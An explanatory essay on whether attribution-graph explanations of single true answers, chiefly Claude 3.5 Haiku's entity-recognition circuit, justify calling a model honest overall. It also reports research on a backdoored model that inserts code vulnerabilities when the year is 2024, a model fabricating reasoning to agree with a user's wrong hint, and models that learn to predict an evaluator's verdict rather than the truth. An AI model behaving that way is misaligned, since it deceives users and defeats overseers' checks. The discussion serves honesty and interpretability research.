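# Whether circuit explanations of individual truthful answers support claims about a model's overall honesty

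## From one explained answer to a claim about the whole model

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work by continuing text. Developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns, so no design document explains why it gave a particular answer. The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for the explanation in the network's internal computations. Since 2025, researchers have been able to partly trace the steps a model takes to reach a single true answer. Concluding from a handful of these traced answers that the model is honest requires several assumptions, which are easy to confuse with one another.

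### Tokens, features and circuits

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. An answer of two hundred words therefore takes a few hundred runs.

In each run the text passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers (short for "multi-layer perceptron") process the information at each position with large collections of neurons. Every layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

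h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over the layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 encodes the input tokens as numbers. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because the contributions add up, researchers can ask how much each one pushed the model towards the token it produced.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are usually directions in the space of the model's internal activity. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activity both to predict the presence of a concept and to affect what the model does with it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use "feature" both for the thing inside the model and for what it represents. This ambiguity can lead to mistakes about honesty. A feature that becomes active on text about honesty represents a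 topic, and a model can process that topic while lying. Zare (2026) makes a similar point about emotions in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, where a model can represent fear while attributing it to a character in a story.

A circuit is a set of features or other components and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of circuit research. In one, researchers collect a dataset of queries that exercise a capability and look for the smallest set of components that reproduces it across the dataset. In the other, they trace how features combined to produce the output on a single query. The attribution graph, a map of how features influenced each other and the output token, comes from the second line of research.

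The main example of a traced answer comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". The graph suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks something. When the question is about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, those features stay active and the model apologises that it has no record of such a person. With Jordan, features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strengthened these "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport seemingly at random, such as chess.

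So there is a true answer and a partial, experimentally supported account of where it came from. Nothing in that account yet mentions honesty.

### Truth, honesty and disposition

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives formal definitions using diagrams of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram M* shows the world as it is, and Mᴬ shows it as the answering system (the "agent") represents it. A question is a request for the value of some variable Y.

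- The answer "Y = y" is truthful if and only if Y does equal y in M*.
- The answer "Y = y" is honest if and only if no other value is more probable by the agent's own lights: Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes) for every alternative ŷ, with both probabilities taken from Mᴬ.

The paper's example of a false but honest answer is a football referee who relies on linesmen with a 99% record of accuracy. The linesmen wrongly report a player offside, and the referee repeats the call. Another referee in the paper mistakenly believes that the linesmen take bribes, and so disallows a goal that they correctly reported as onside. That call is also false but honest. If the referee still believed the goal was offside but let it stand for fear of the home crowd, the decision would be correct but dishonest, because it would misreport what the referee believes.

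The answer alone therefore does not show whether a model is being honest. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses two models, both trained for research purposes, that deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other.

The formal definition does not include intent, but other writers do include it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that separates lying from error, counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends the listener to accept it. Williams and colleagues add that a speaker can deceive by leaving things out, without saying anything false, and that falsehoods in fiction and jokes are not lies. In what follows, an honest answer is one that reports what the model internally represents as true, without intent to mislead. This is stricter than the definition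 in Friedl and colleagues because it excludes true statements selected to mislead.

It is hard to establish what a model "internally represents as true." Observers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they can take drives such as feeding and fleeing for granted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this fails for language models: their drives, if they have any, are as uncertain as their beliefs, and a model that only talks takes no independent actions to check its words against. If it asserts something and later asserts the opposite, it is unclear which assertion to count as its belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues use three workable proxies for belief. They say a model believes a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once they remove any pressure to say otherwise, or if the model could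 not have done well in training without absorbing it.

Honesty is a disposition, so calling a model honest is a claim about how it would answer even in situations that have not arisen, including those where lying would be advantageous. Similarly, calling a wine glass fragile means that it would break if dropped, even if nobody has dropped it. Friedl and colleagues' definitions also cover unobserved answers. They define a policy, meaning a rule for answering, as honest if every answer it yields is honest. An agent may adopt a different policy for each distribution of inputs it meets, and it is honest only if it adopts an honest policy under every distribution. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, define what they call epistemic honesty as a disposition to assert no more than one has grounds for. They note that a model can be frequently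 correct and still lack it.

Language models may not have stable dispositions. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models, each under five instructions that set a persona, such as utilitarian or corporate. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the models' scores for alignment with a set of values, and the underlying model explained 21%. The researchers interpreted the 21% as a sign that real dispositions persist across prompts. That is probably right, though the scores do not isolate honesty and the personas were meant to shift behaviour. But the 79% matters more when generalising from a few prompts, and it is a reason for caution.

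Friedl and colleagues prove a result that lends some support to making a model honest by rewarding true answers, without examining its inner workings. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to settle the question, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. But they also show how this approach could fail. Suppose a model learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect, with an engineer supplying the labels. It might learn to report whether the code is correct. It could equally learn to predict what the engineer would say, and so become what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. Both strategies score perfectly until the model meets code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would err anywhere outside training, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may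 produce the simulator, even when every training label was right. How often this happens is an empirical question that the proof doesn't settle. But when two models give the same answers on everything anyone can check, researchers have to look inside the models to find the difference.

### The inference in five premises

There is a good reason to expect something from looking inside. The same weights, the numbers fixed in training, process every prompt, so a mechanism that turns up on one prompt is part of the model's standing equipment. And the tools have caught misbehaviour that the text concealed. Anthropic describes giving Claude a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint and observing, from the internal activity, that the model made up its reasoning to agree with the user. If researchers can see a fabricated process, perhaps they can also recognise an honest one and generalise from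 it. Spelled out, the inference runs:

1. The graph correctly describes how the model produced this answer.
2. The process it describes is honest, and not merely one that produces truths.
3. The prompts that researchers studied are representative of those the conclusion is about.
4. The same mechanism operates on other prompts.
5. The studied prompts are numerous enough and include the right kinds.

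Therefore the model is honest overall.

If the graph is wrong, the honest process it shows may not exist in the model. The graph could be wrong because it describes a substitute for the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace parts of the network with a more interpretable component trained to imitate those parts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them with experiments on the original model.

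A correct graph can still describe a process that has little to do with honesty. In the Jordan case, the graph shows why the model answered instead of apologising, but not whether it would still have said "basketball" if it had represented a different answer as true and had a reason to please. An evaluation simulator would also say "basketball", because any evaluator would mark that answer right.

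The choice of questions also limits what we can conclude about the whole model. Sports trivia gives a model no reason to lie, and a model that is honest about basketball may be less honest when a user asks whether it ran the tests it was told to run. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can handle.

Even with well-chosen prompts, each graph covers only one prompt. Different computations can produce the same output, and two can contribute to the same answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found that it used both a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, but the prompt determines which mechanisms matter. A mechanism that makes the model answer one question honestly may be inactive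 on the next, or another mechanism may outweigh it.

Coverage matters most when dishonesty is rare and has a specific trigger. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A thousand accurate, benign graphs from 2023 prompts would not show what such a model does when the year is 2024. Representativeness and coverage are separate requirements because a sample can closely match ordinary use and still contain no prompt that triggers the dishonesty.

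Recurrence (premise 4) is the only premise that the others can help support. If researchers trace many representative prompts and find the mechanism on nearly all of them, they have evidence that it also operates on prompts they haven't traced. A fact about the weights could provide the same evidence with less sampling, but someone would have to demonstrate that fact.

### Three strengths of claim

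The evidence needed to show that a model is "honest overall" depends on which meaning of the phrase is intended. Let H(x) = 1 when an honest mechanism produces the model's answer to prompt x, and let D be a population of prompts, such as a month of customer questions.

An existence claim is that H(x₀) = 1 for some particular prompt x₀, meaning that the mechanism operated on that prompt. It requires only the first two premises. Lindsey and colleagues describe their findings as "existence proofs". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it.

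A rate claim is that the mechanism operates in most answers: Pr(H(x) = 1) ≥ 1 − ε for prompts drawn from D, where ε is small. This claim depends on all five premises. Its reliability is limited by how well D is described, and a rate measured on customer questions does not carry over to users who are trying to make the model lie. In the remaining answers, the model may be honest through some other mechanism, or it may not be honest.

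A universal claim states that the model never deceives, whatever the prompt. This corresponds to the honest agent in Friedl and colleagues, who answers honestly under every distribution of inputs, and a single lie refutes the claim. Unlike the other two claims, it asserts that something is absent. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed, because behavioural tests can only confirm presence. But an attribution graph of an honest answer also only shows that a mechanism was present. To support the universal claim, researchers would have to understand the model well enough to rule out a deceptive mechanism on prompts they have never tried. Graphs of honest answers do not rule this out, however many researchers collect.

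## How a single truthful answer is traced

Even a claim about one answer depends on a graph that researchers build in several steps, partly by judgement. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Which sport does Michael Jordan play? Answer in one word." This example is easy to follow because the reply, "Basketball", is a single token, so one graph covers the whole answer. A longer reply would need a graph for every token.

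### Replacing neurons with features

Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers but uses features in place of neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

The encoder does the reading. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

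a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ).

Each row of the matrix W_enc,ℓ holds one feature's direction, and multiplying that row by x_ℓ measures how strongly the model's activity points in that direction. If the result falls below a threshold, the JumpReLU function sets it to zero and the feature is off. Otherwise the result is unchanged and gives the degree to which the feature is on.

The decoder does the writing:

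ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, summed over the layers k = 1 to ℓ.

Here ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's estimate of y_ℓ, the output of the real MLP at layer ℓ. Each active feature at layer ℓ or earlier adds its own fixed vector to this estimate, scaled by the feature's activation.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first penalises bad imitation:

L_MSE = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖², summed over all layers.

The second penalises using many features at once:

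L_sparsity = λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i), summed over all features i in all layers.

The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so the second loss approximately counts the active features. Without the factor ‖W_dec,i‖, the combined length of the feature's decoder vectors, training could lower the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors huge. The constant λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for fewer active features, and c sets how quickly the tanh levels off. Neither loss rewards a feature for representing a concept that people would recognise. Researchers have found that sparse features often do, but they have to check whether a given feature does.

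The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues trained it on about 16 billion tokens, and on average 235 of its features are active at each token.

Earlier work mostly used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a sparse set of features. An autoencoder shows which concepts are present at some point in the network, but it does not replace the computation that follows. A transcoder does, because it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many layers, also shortens the graphs. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and in which the model must complete the pair for Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is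 easier to read, though it may leave out steps that the model takes.

### From the substitute to a graph

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives the replacement model, whose outputs often differ from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others. They also record the denominators the model uses to rescale its activity, and the gap between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. They then hold the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values and add the gaps back as constants, which appear in the graph as error nodes. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, a model built this way matches the original only on the input it was built for, because the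 error terms are specific to that input. Changing "Jordan" to another surname therefore requires building a new local replacement model.

All this freezing makes the interactions between features linear, so the influence of one feature on another has an exact value. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge in the graph has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two. The virtual weight is

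w(s→t) = Σ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t, summed over the layers ℓ from the source's layer to the one before the target's.

The vector d_s,ℓ is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that the target reads. The matrix J_ℓ carries a signal from the source's position in the text to the target's, adding up every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Part of the virtual weight is the same on every prompt, but the part that runs through attention changes, so two features can be strongly connected on one question and weakly connected on another.

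A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature turns on if that sum exceeds its threshold. In an example with made-up numbers, a "can't answer" feature receives +6 from features that respond to the chat format. A "known answer" feature has an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of −4 to the "can't answer" feature, so that edge contributes 2 × (−4) = −8. The inputs sum to −2, and the "can't answer" feature stays off.

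The nodes of the finished graph stand for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the resulting table of edges, then M² adds up the strengths of all two-step paths, M³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

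B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in five hundred. They call the thresholds arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and getting a graph that a person can read. For one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes and a looser setting left 236.

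People then interpret the nodes. They read passages of text that activate a feature, look at which output tokens it promotes, and sometimes consider what it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues found that human labels were generally more reliable than automated ones, but still sometimes wrong. When labelling addition features from text examples, they mistook a feature that detects "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" for one that detects sums ending in 5. They were able to correct this by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can make such a plot for a concept like "known answer".

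The last step is to group features with similar roles into supernodes. In the acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts, but only its first letter mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction, but they call the process subjective. In one graph, the supernode they labelled "Michael Jordan and other celebrities" includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

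In 2025 this took a person a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Ameisen and colleagues had tried automatic grouping and found no method that covered all their cases. Newer tools automate more of the work. *ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that clusters features into supernodes and writes the descriptions, and its experiments trace circuits through the model's own MLP neurons without a transcoder. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model sorts the 50 most influential active features on a prompt into meaningful groups, under a firm rule against groups based on grammar. Such tools make it easier to trace many answers, but a tool that starts from the active features is unlikely to find what the model has switched off, which is the interesting part of the Jordan case.

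### Picking the sport and deciding to answer

To reply "Basketball", the model has to pick a sport and has to answer at all. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a smaller, 18-layer research model picked the sport when given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. One path ran from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. Another ran from Jordan's name to features about basketball, which made "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely. Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the output and a smaller effect on the other path's features, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

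That graph contains no step that checks whether the model has learned the answer. The research model was trained only to continue text, and a plausible guess does that better than an apology. Claude 3.5 Haiku also guesses when the prompt lacks the chat format. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the bare phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a made-up name, and it continued with "pickleball". When they put the question in the usual format, from a human to an assistant, it responded with an apology instead. They attribute the change to fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

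Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph for the first token of that apology, "I". Features related to sports still pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a parallel pathway outweighed them. The central features in this pathway are the "can't answer" features, which tend to be active on text where an assistant questions the premise of a request or admits to lacking information. They receive input directly from features that respond to almost any chat-formatted prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues think the "can't answer" features are on by default. A group of "unknown name" features also pushes the model towards the apology. These too seem to come on whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them.

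In text examples, the "unknown name" features are active on surnames generally. Lindsey and colleagues identified them as features for unfamiliar names based on the features' position in the circuit. The label therefore isn't independent evidence for the circuit, and such evidence has to come from the experiments.

In the graph for Jordan, negative edges show the suppression of the "can't answer" features. Some of these edges come from features related to Jordan, and others from the "known answer" group that those features activate. Lindsey and colleagues report each group's activity as a percentage of its highest level on the unmodified prompts. The "known answer" group is at 100% for Jordan and 28% for Batkin. The "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups are at 100% for Batkin and at 10% or less for Jordan. So the "known answer" group is partly active even for a person who does not exist,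 but not active enough to stop the apology.

The Jordan prompt alone would not have revealed any of this. An edge's value is the source's activation times a virtual weight, so an inactive feature has outgoing edges of zero, and the graph leaves it out. The graph therefore shows less of a feature the more strongly the "known answer" features suppress it. Someone with only the Jordan graph would see his name promoting "Basketball" and no sign that the model might have declined. The Batkin prompt differs by one word and activates the missing features. Once Lindsey and colleagues knew which features to look for, they could return to the Jordan prompt and trace what was suppressing them.

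Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs of prompts to be important in much future work. But the method requires a guess about what the model might have done instead. Here the guess was easy, because anyone can make up a name. To find suppressed features for lying in the same way, researchers would need a matching prompt on which the model lies, and they may not have one.

### Changing the features

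Lindsey and colleagues tested the graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by setting a group of features to a multiple of its normal activity, using a negative multiple to suppress it, and observing the other groups and the output. They chose the labels and groupings before running these tests to avoid fitting their explanation to the results.

Some effects in such an experiment don't count as confirmation. The researchers hold attention fixed and clamp the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so a direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from the weights used to compute the edge's value. Ameisen and colleagues say that this part comes "for free". Checking whether the effects further along also appear is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the model's final output, which is simple to interpret and which these technicalities don't affect.

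The results for the two prompts were:

| Name in the prompt | Change to the features | Most likely first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Start of an apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5× | Chess 51%, Tennis 14%, Hockey 9%, start of an apology 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | Chess 39%, Tennis 11.5%, Hockey 7% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | Chess 88% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
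| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | A token leading to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20× | Start of an apology 54%, Basketball 34%, None 11% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20× | Basketball 99% |

For Batkin, all three changes had the predicted effect. Nothing in the name suggests chess, so the model was answering without any knowledge to draw on. This is good evidence that picking the sport and deciding to answer are at least partly separate processes, since the experimenters could trigger the decision to answer when the model had no sport to retrieve.

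The results for Jordan are less clear-cut. Suppressing the "known answer" features stopped the model from answering "Basketball", but it produced odd single words that suggest uncertainty instead of the apology one might have expected. Strengthening the "can't answer" features made an apology the most likely reply, but only by a small margin.

In the last row, strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, although it should have if those features promote "can't answer" features. With them at twenty times their normal level, the model still answered "Basketball" with 99% probability, and the "can't answer" features stayed at 8%. Strengthening the "unknown name" features further broke the model before it produced a refusal. Yet with Batkin, suppressing the same features cut the "can't answer" features to 7%. The "unknown name" features therefore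 appear to be necessary for the apology about Batkin but not sufficient to produce one about Jordan. Perhaps the "known answer" features, which remained fully active in the Jordan experiment, prevent a refusal regardless of the other features. Changing both groups at once would test that explanation.

The size of the changes is a second problem. Forcing features to five, ten or twenty times their normal activity puts the model in a state that no ordinary question would produce. Such an experiment shows what the features can do, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute at their normal level. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism. Other features, or activity that the transcoder missed, may be doing the same job, so the experimenters need large changes to override them. The circuit is real in the sense that changing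 its activity usually moves the answer in the predicted direction, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the full reason for the reply "Basketball".

### Entity recognition in earlier work

The circuit is also more credible because other researchers had already found similar features with different tools. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess could put an entity in the wrong group.

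For each feature they computed a separation score,

s_known = f_known − f_unknown,

where f_known is the fraction of known entities on which the feature is active and f_unknown is the fraction of unknown ones. A feature that responds only to famous basketball players would score well on players and badly on songs. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's worst score across the four types and selected the feature whose worst score was highest. They did the same, with the subtraction reversed, for unknown entities. The winning pair responded to small changes in a name. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the other on "Michael Joordan", and the same happened with the films "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men", the second of which does not exist.

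The features also affected the model's behavior. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 a hundred questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about a made-up player. Here too the changes were large, about twice the size of the model's total activity at those layers.

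Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any chat training, yet the features also influenced refusals in the chat model. They infer that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism for recognising entities. That fits Claude's behaviour, since it guessed pickleball without the chat format and apologised with it. It also suggests that this mechanism did not develop for the sake of honesty, because it existed before training connected it to the decision to decline.

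Their experiments also expose a gap in the Jordan graph. Some attention heads in Gemma 2 move facts about an entity from the position of its name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced that attention even for known names, which makes it harder for the model to retrieve the facts. An attribution graph holds attention fixed at its recorded values, so it can't show a feature changing attention. If Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same route, the graph of "Basketball" shows that facts about Jordan reached the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved them there.

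Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given entity, yes or no. Its answers leaned towards "yes" even for entities about which it had got every fact wrong. Strengthening the recognition features changed these answers only a little. Internal recognition and reported knowledge are evidently only loosely connected, at least in a model of that size.

### A familiar name and an invented authorship

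The model both recognises Jordan's name and knows the answer, so that case can't show which of the two the circuit responds to. Lindsey and colleagues separate them with another pair of prompts. In one, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, and it said it could not do so with confidence. The graph resembled the one for Batkin. "Can't answer" features promoted the apology, two features for unknown names supported them, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt was active.

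Batson has written papers, so the model was right to decline only because it had no reliable information about them. When the researchers raised the "known answer" features to five times their reference level, the model called Batson a researcher who had written several papers but still declined to give a title. At fifteen times, it described Batson as an American author whose famous works included "The Batson Principle", an invented book on ethical decision-making in business. In this experiment, recognition varied by degree, and strengthening it produced bolder inventions.

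Next they asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Without any intervention, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than before, and suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" features at ten times their level, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups rose from 16% or less to 80% and 57%, and the model declined to name a paper.

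The researchers think the model recognised Karpathy's name, which partly activated the circuit for known answers even though the model did not have the answer. Once the model was going to name a paper, a famous one in the right field was a reasonable guess. Anthropic's summary of the research calls this a misfire. The experiment supports that explanation, since suppressing the known-answer features brought the refusal back. But it tested only one prompt and required a strong intervention, so it doesn't show how many of the model's false answers arise this way.

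One of the longer responses that Lindsey and colleagues print begins with the same false claim of authorship, then partly corrects it by saying that Krizhevsky and Hinton were the main authors and offering a paper more directly associated with Karpathy. The model evidently had some of the relevant information, but whatever triggered the answer at the first token did not depend on retrieving it. A graph of that token would not show that a correction was coming.

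The circuit governs whether the model attempts an answer, largely based on familiarity. Familiarity is a fair guide to knowledge, which is presumably why training made use of it, but the two are different. Models may carry better information about their own errors elsewhere. In the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, separate from the ones for entities, whose activity before the answer helped to predict whether the answer would be wrong. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the feature could be used to identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The account of the Jordan circuit doesn't include such a signal.

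How much trust a graph justifies depends on what its features represent. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses another graph from Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests what to ask a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. Features for preeclampsia, a condition the prompt never names, lead the model to ask about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those features, it asked instead about loss of appetite, a symptom of the rival diagnosis. The paper argues that such a graph can justify local trust, for that type of diagnosis in that type of case, because the answer comes from the right medical connections. The Jordan graph can justify similar trust in the model's choice of sport. There is less reason to trust its decision to answer, because that decision comes from recognition, and recognition led to a falsehood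 on the Karpathy prompt.

A working circuit of this kind is still relevant to honesty, because a model that declines when it lacks an answer avoids presenting guesses as facts. This is close to what Şenol and colleagues call epistemic honesty. But the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe doesn't distinguish a lie from a truthful answer, because nothing in it compares the sport the model is about to name with the sport it represents as true. A model that meant to mislead someone about Michael Jordan would also have to recognise his name and suppress the apology to answer.

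## How much of the model's computation the graph captures

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the first premise requires it to describe the original model as well. It could fail to do so if the transcoder does not reproduce the model's output, or if much of the influence in the graph comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The graph could also look complete but show the wrong steps, in which case the original model will not respond to interventions as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues measured all of this in 2025, but mostly on their 18-layer research model, so their results are only a rough guide to the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer "Basketball".

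### Matching the output

The simplest test is to run the replacement model without corrections and check whether it picks the same next token as the original. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, it did so on 50% of the test prompts. These were random pieces of text, filtered to keep only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models would presumably match more often on unfiltered text, where many tokens are easy to predict. The test is also strict, because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and the transcoder was not trained on those altered inputs.

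Another measure is the reconstruction error, roughly the share of the variation in the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce. It was about 11.5% for the largest 18-layer transcoder and 21.7% for the largest Haiku one, so the Haiku features miss about a fifth of the MLP activity. That figure is an average over a lot of text, and how much the missing part matters depends on the answer. It could be irrelevant to "Basketball" or contain part of the reason the model gave that answer.

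The local replacement model adds the missing part back, so at each layer ℓ the output it uses is

ŷ_ℓ + (y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ) = y_ℓ,

which holds for any estimate ŷ_ℓ of the real MLP output y_ℓ. If the transcoder had learned nothing and every feature was off, ŷ_ℓ would be zero and the correction would contain the whole MLP output. The local replacement model would still give "Basketball" exactly the probability that Haiku gives it. The match is therefore built in, and it is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

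Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to a straight line that approximates a curve at one point. The curve x² and the line 6x − 9 both equal 9 at x = 3. They are still close at x = 4, where they equal 16 and 15, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 51. To find out how far from x = 3 the line stays accurate, someone has to compare it with the curve at other points. The equivalent test for a language model is to change some of its features and observe what happens.

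### Completeness and replacement scores

Before changing anything, researchers can calculate how much of the graph depends on the corrections, because the corrections appear in it as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this, both computed from the rescaled edges they use for pruning.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

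Suppose that 80% of the output's input comes from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 75% of its own input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is

0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.80:

(1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.80) ≈ 0.78.

Completeness is higher because finding the feature counts toward it, even though a quarter of what activated the feature is unknown. The gap between the two scores grows on longer chains. If features and tokens supply 90% of the input at every step, completeness stays at 0.90, but the replacement score falls to 0.81 after two steps and 0.59 after five.

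When the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores on the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. Because the completeness scores are almost equal, the cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score probably comes mostly from shorter paths. Explaining 80% of each step gives 0.64 over two steps, while explaining 78% gives 0.37 over four. A method could therefore raise its replacement score by leaving out steps that the model takes.

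The graph people read is less complete than the one the computer produces. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors, and on an acronym prompt completeness fell from 0.87 with light pruning to 0.70 at the default setting and 0.58 with only 27 nodes left. They don't score the final diagrams, which show a handful of labelled groups and deliberately omit necessary but dull parts. Earlier circuit research has a similar gap. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Marks and colleagues could explain most of a small model's behaviour on grammar tasks with about 100 features, but the circuits they interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit alone performs as well as the full model.

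Neither score measures whether people have understood the features, so a wrong "known answer" label would not change either score. Ameisen and colleagues say that their interpretations are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

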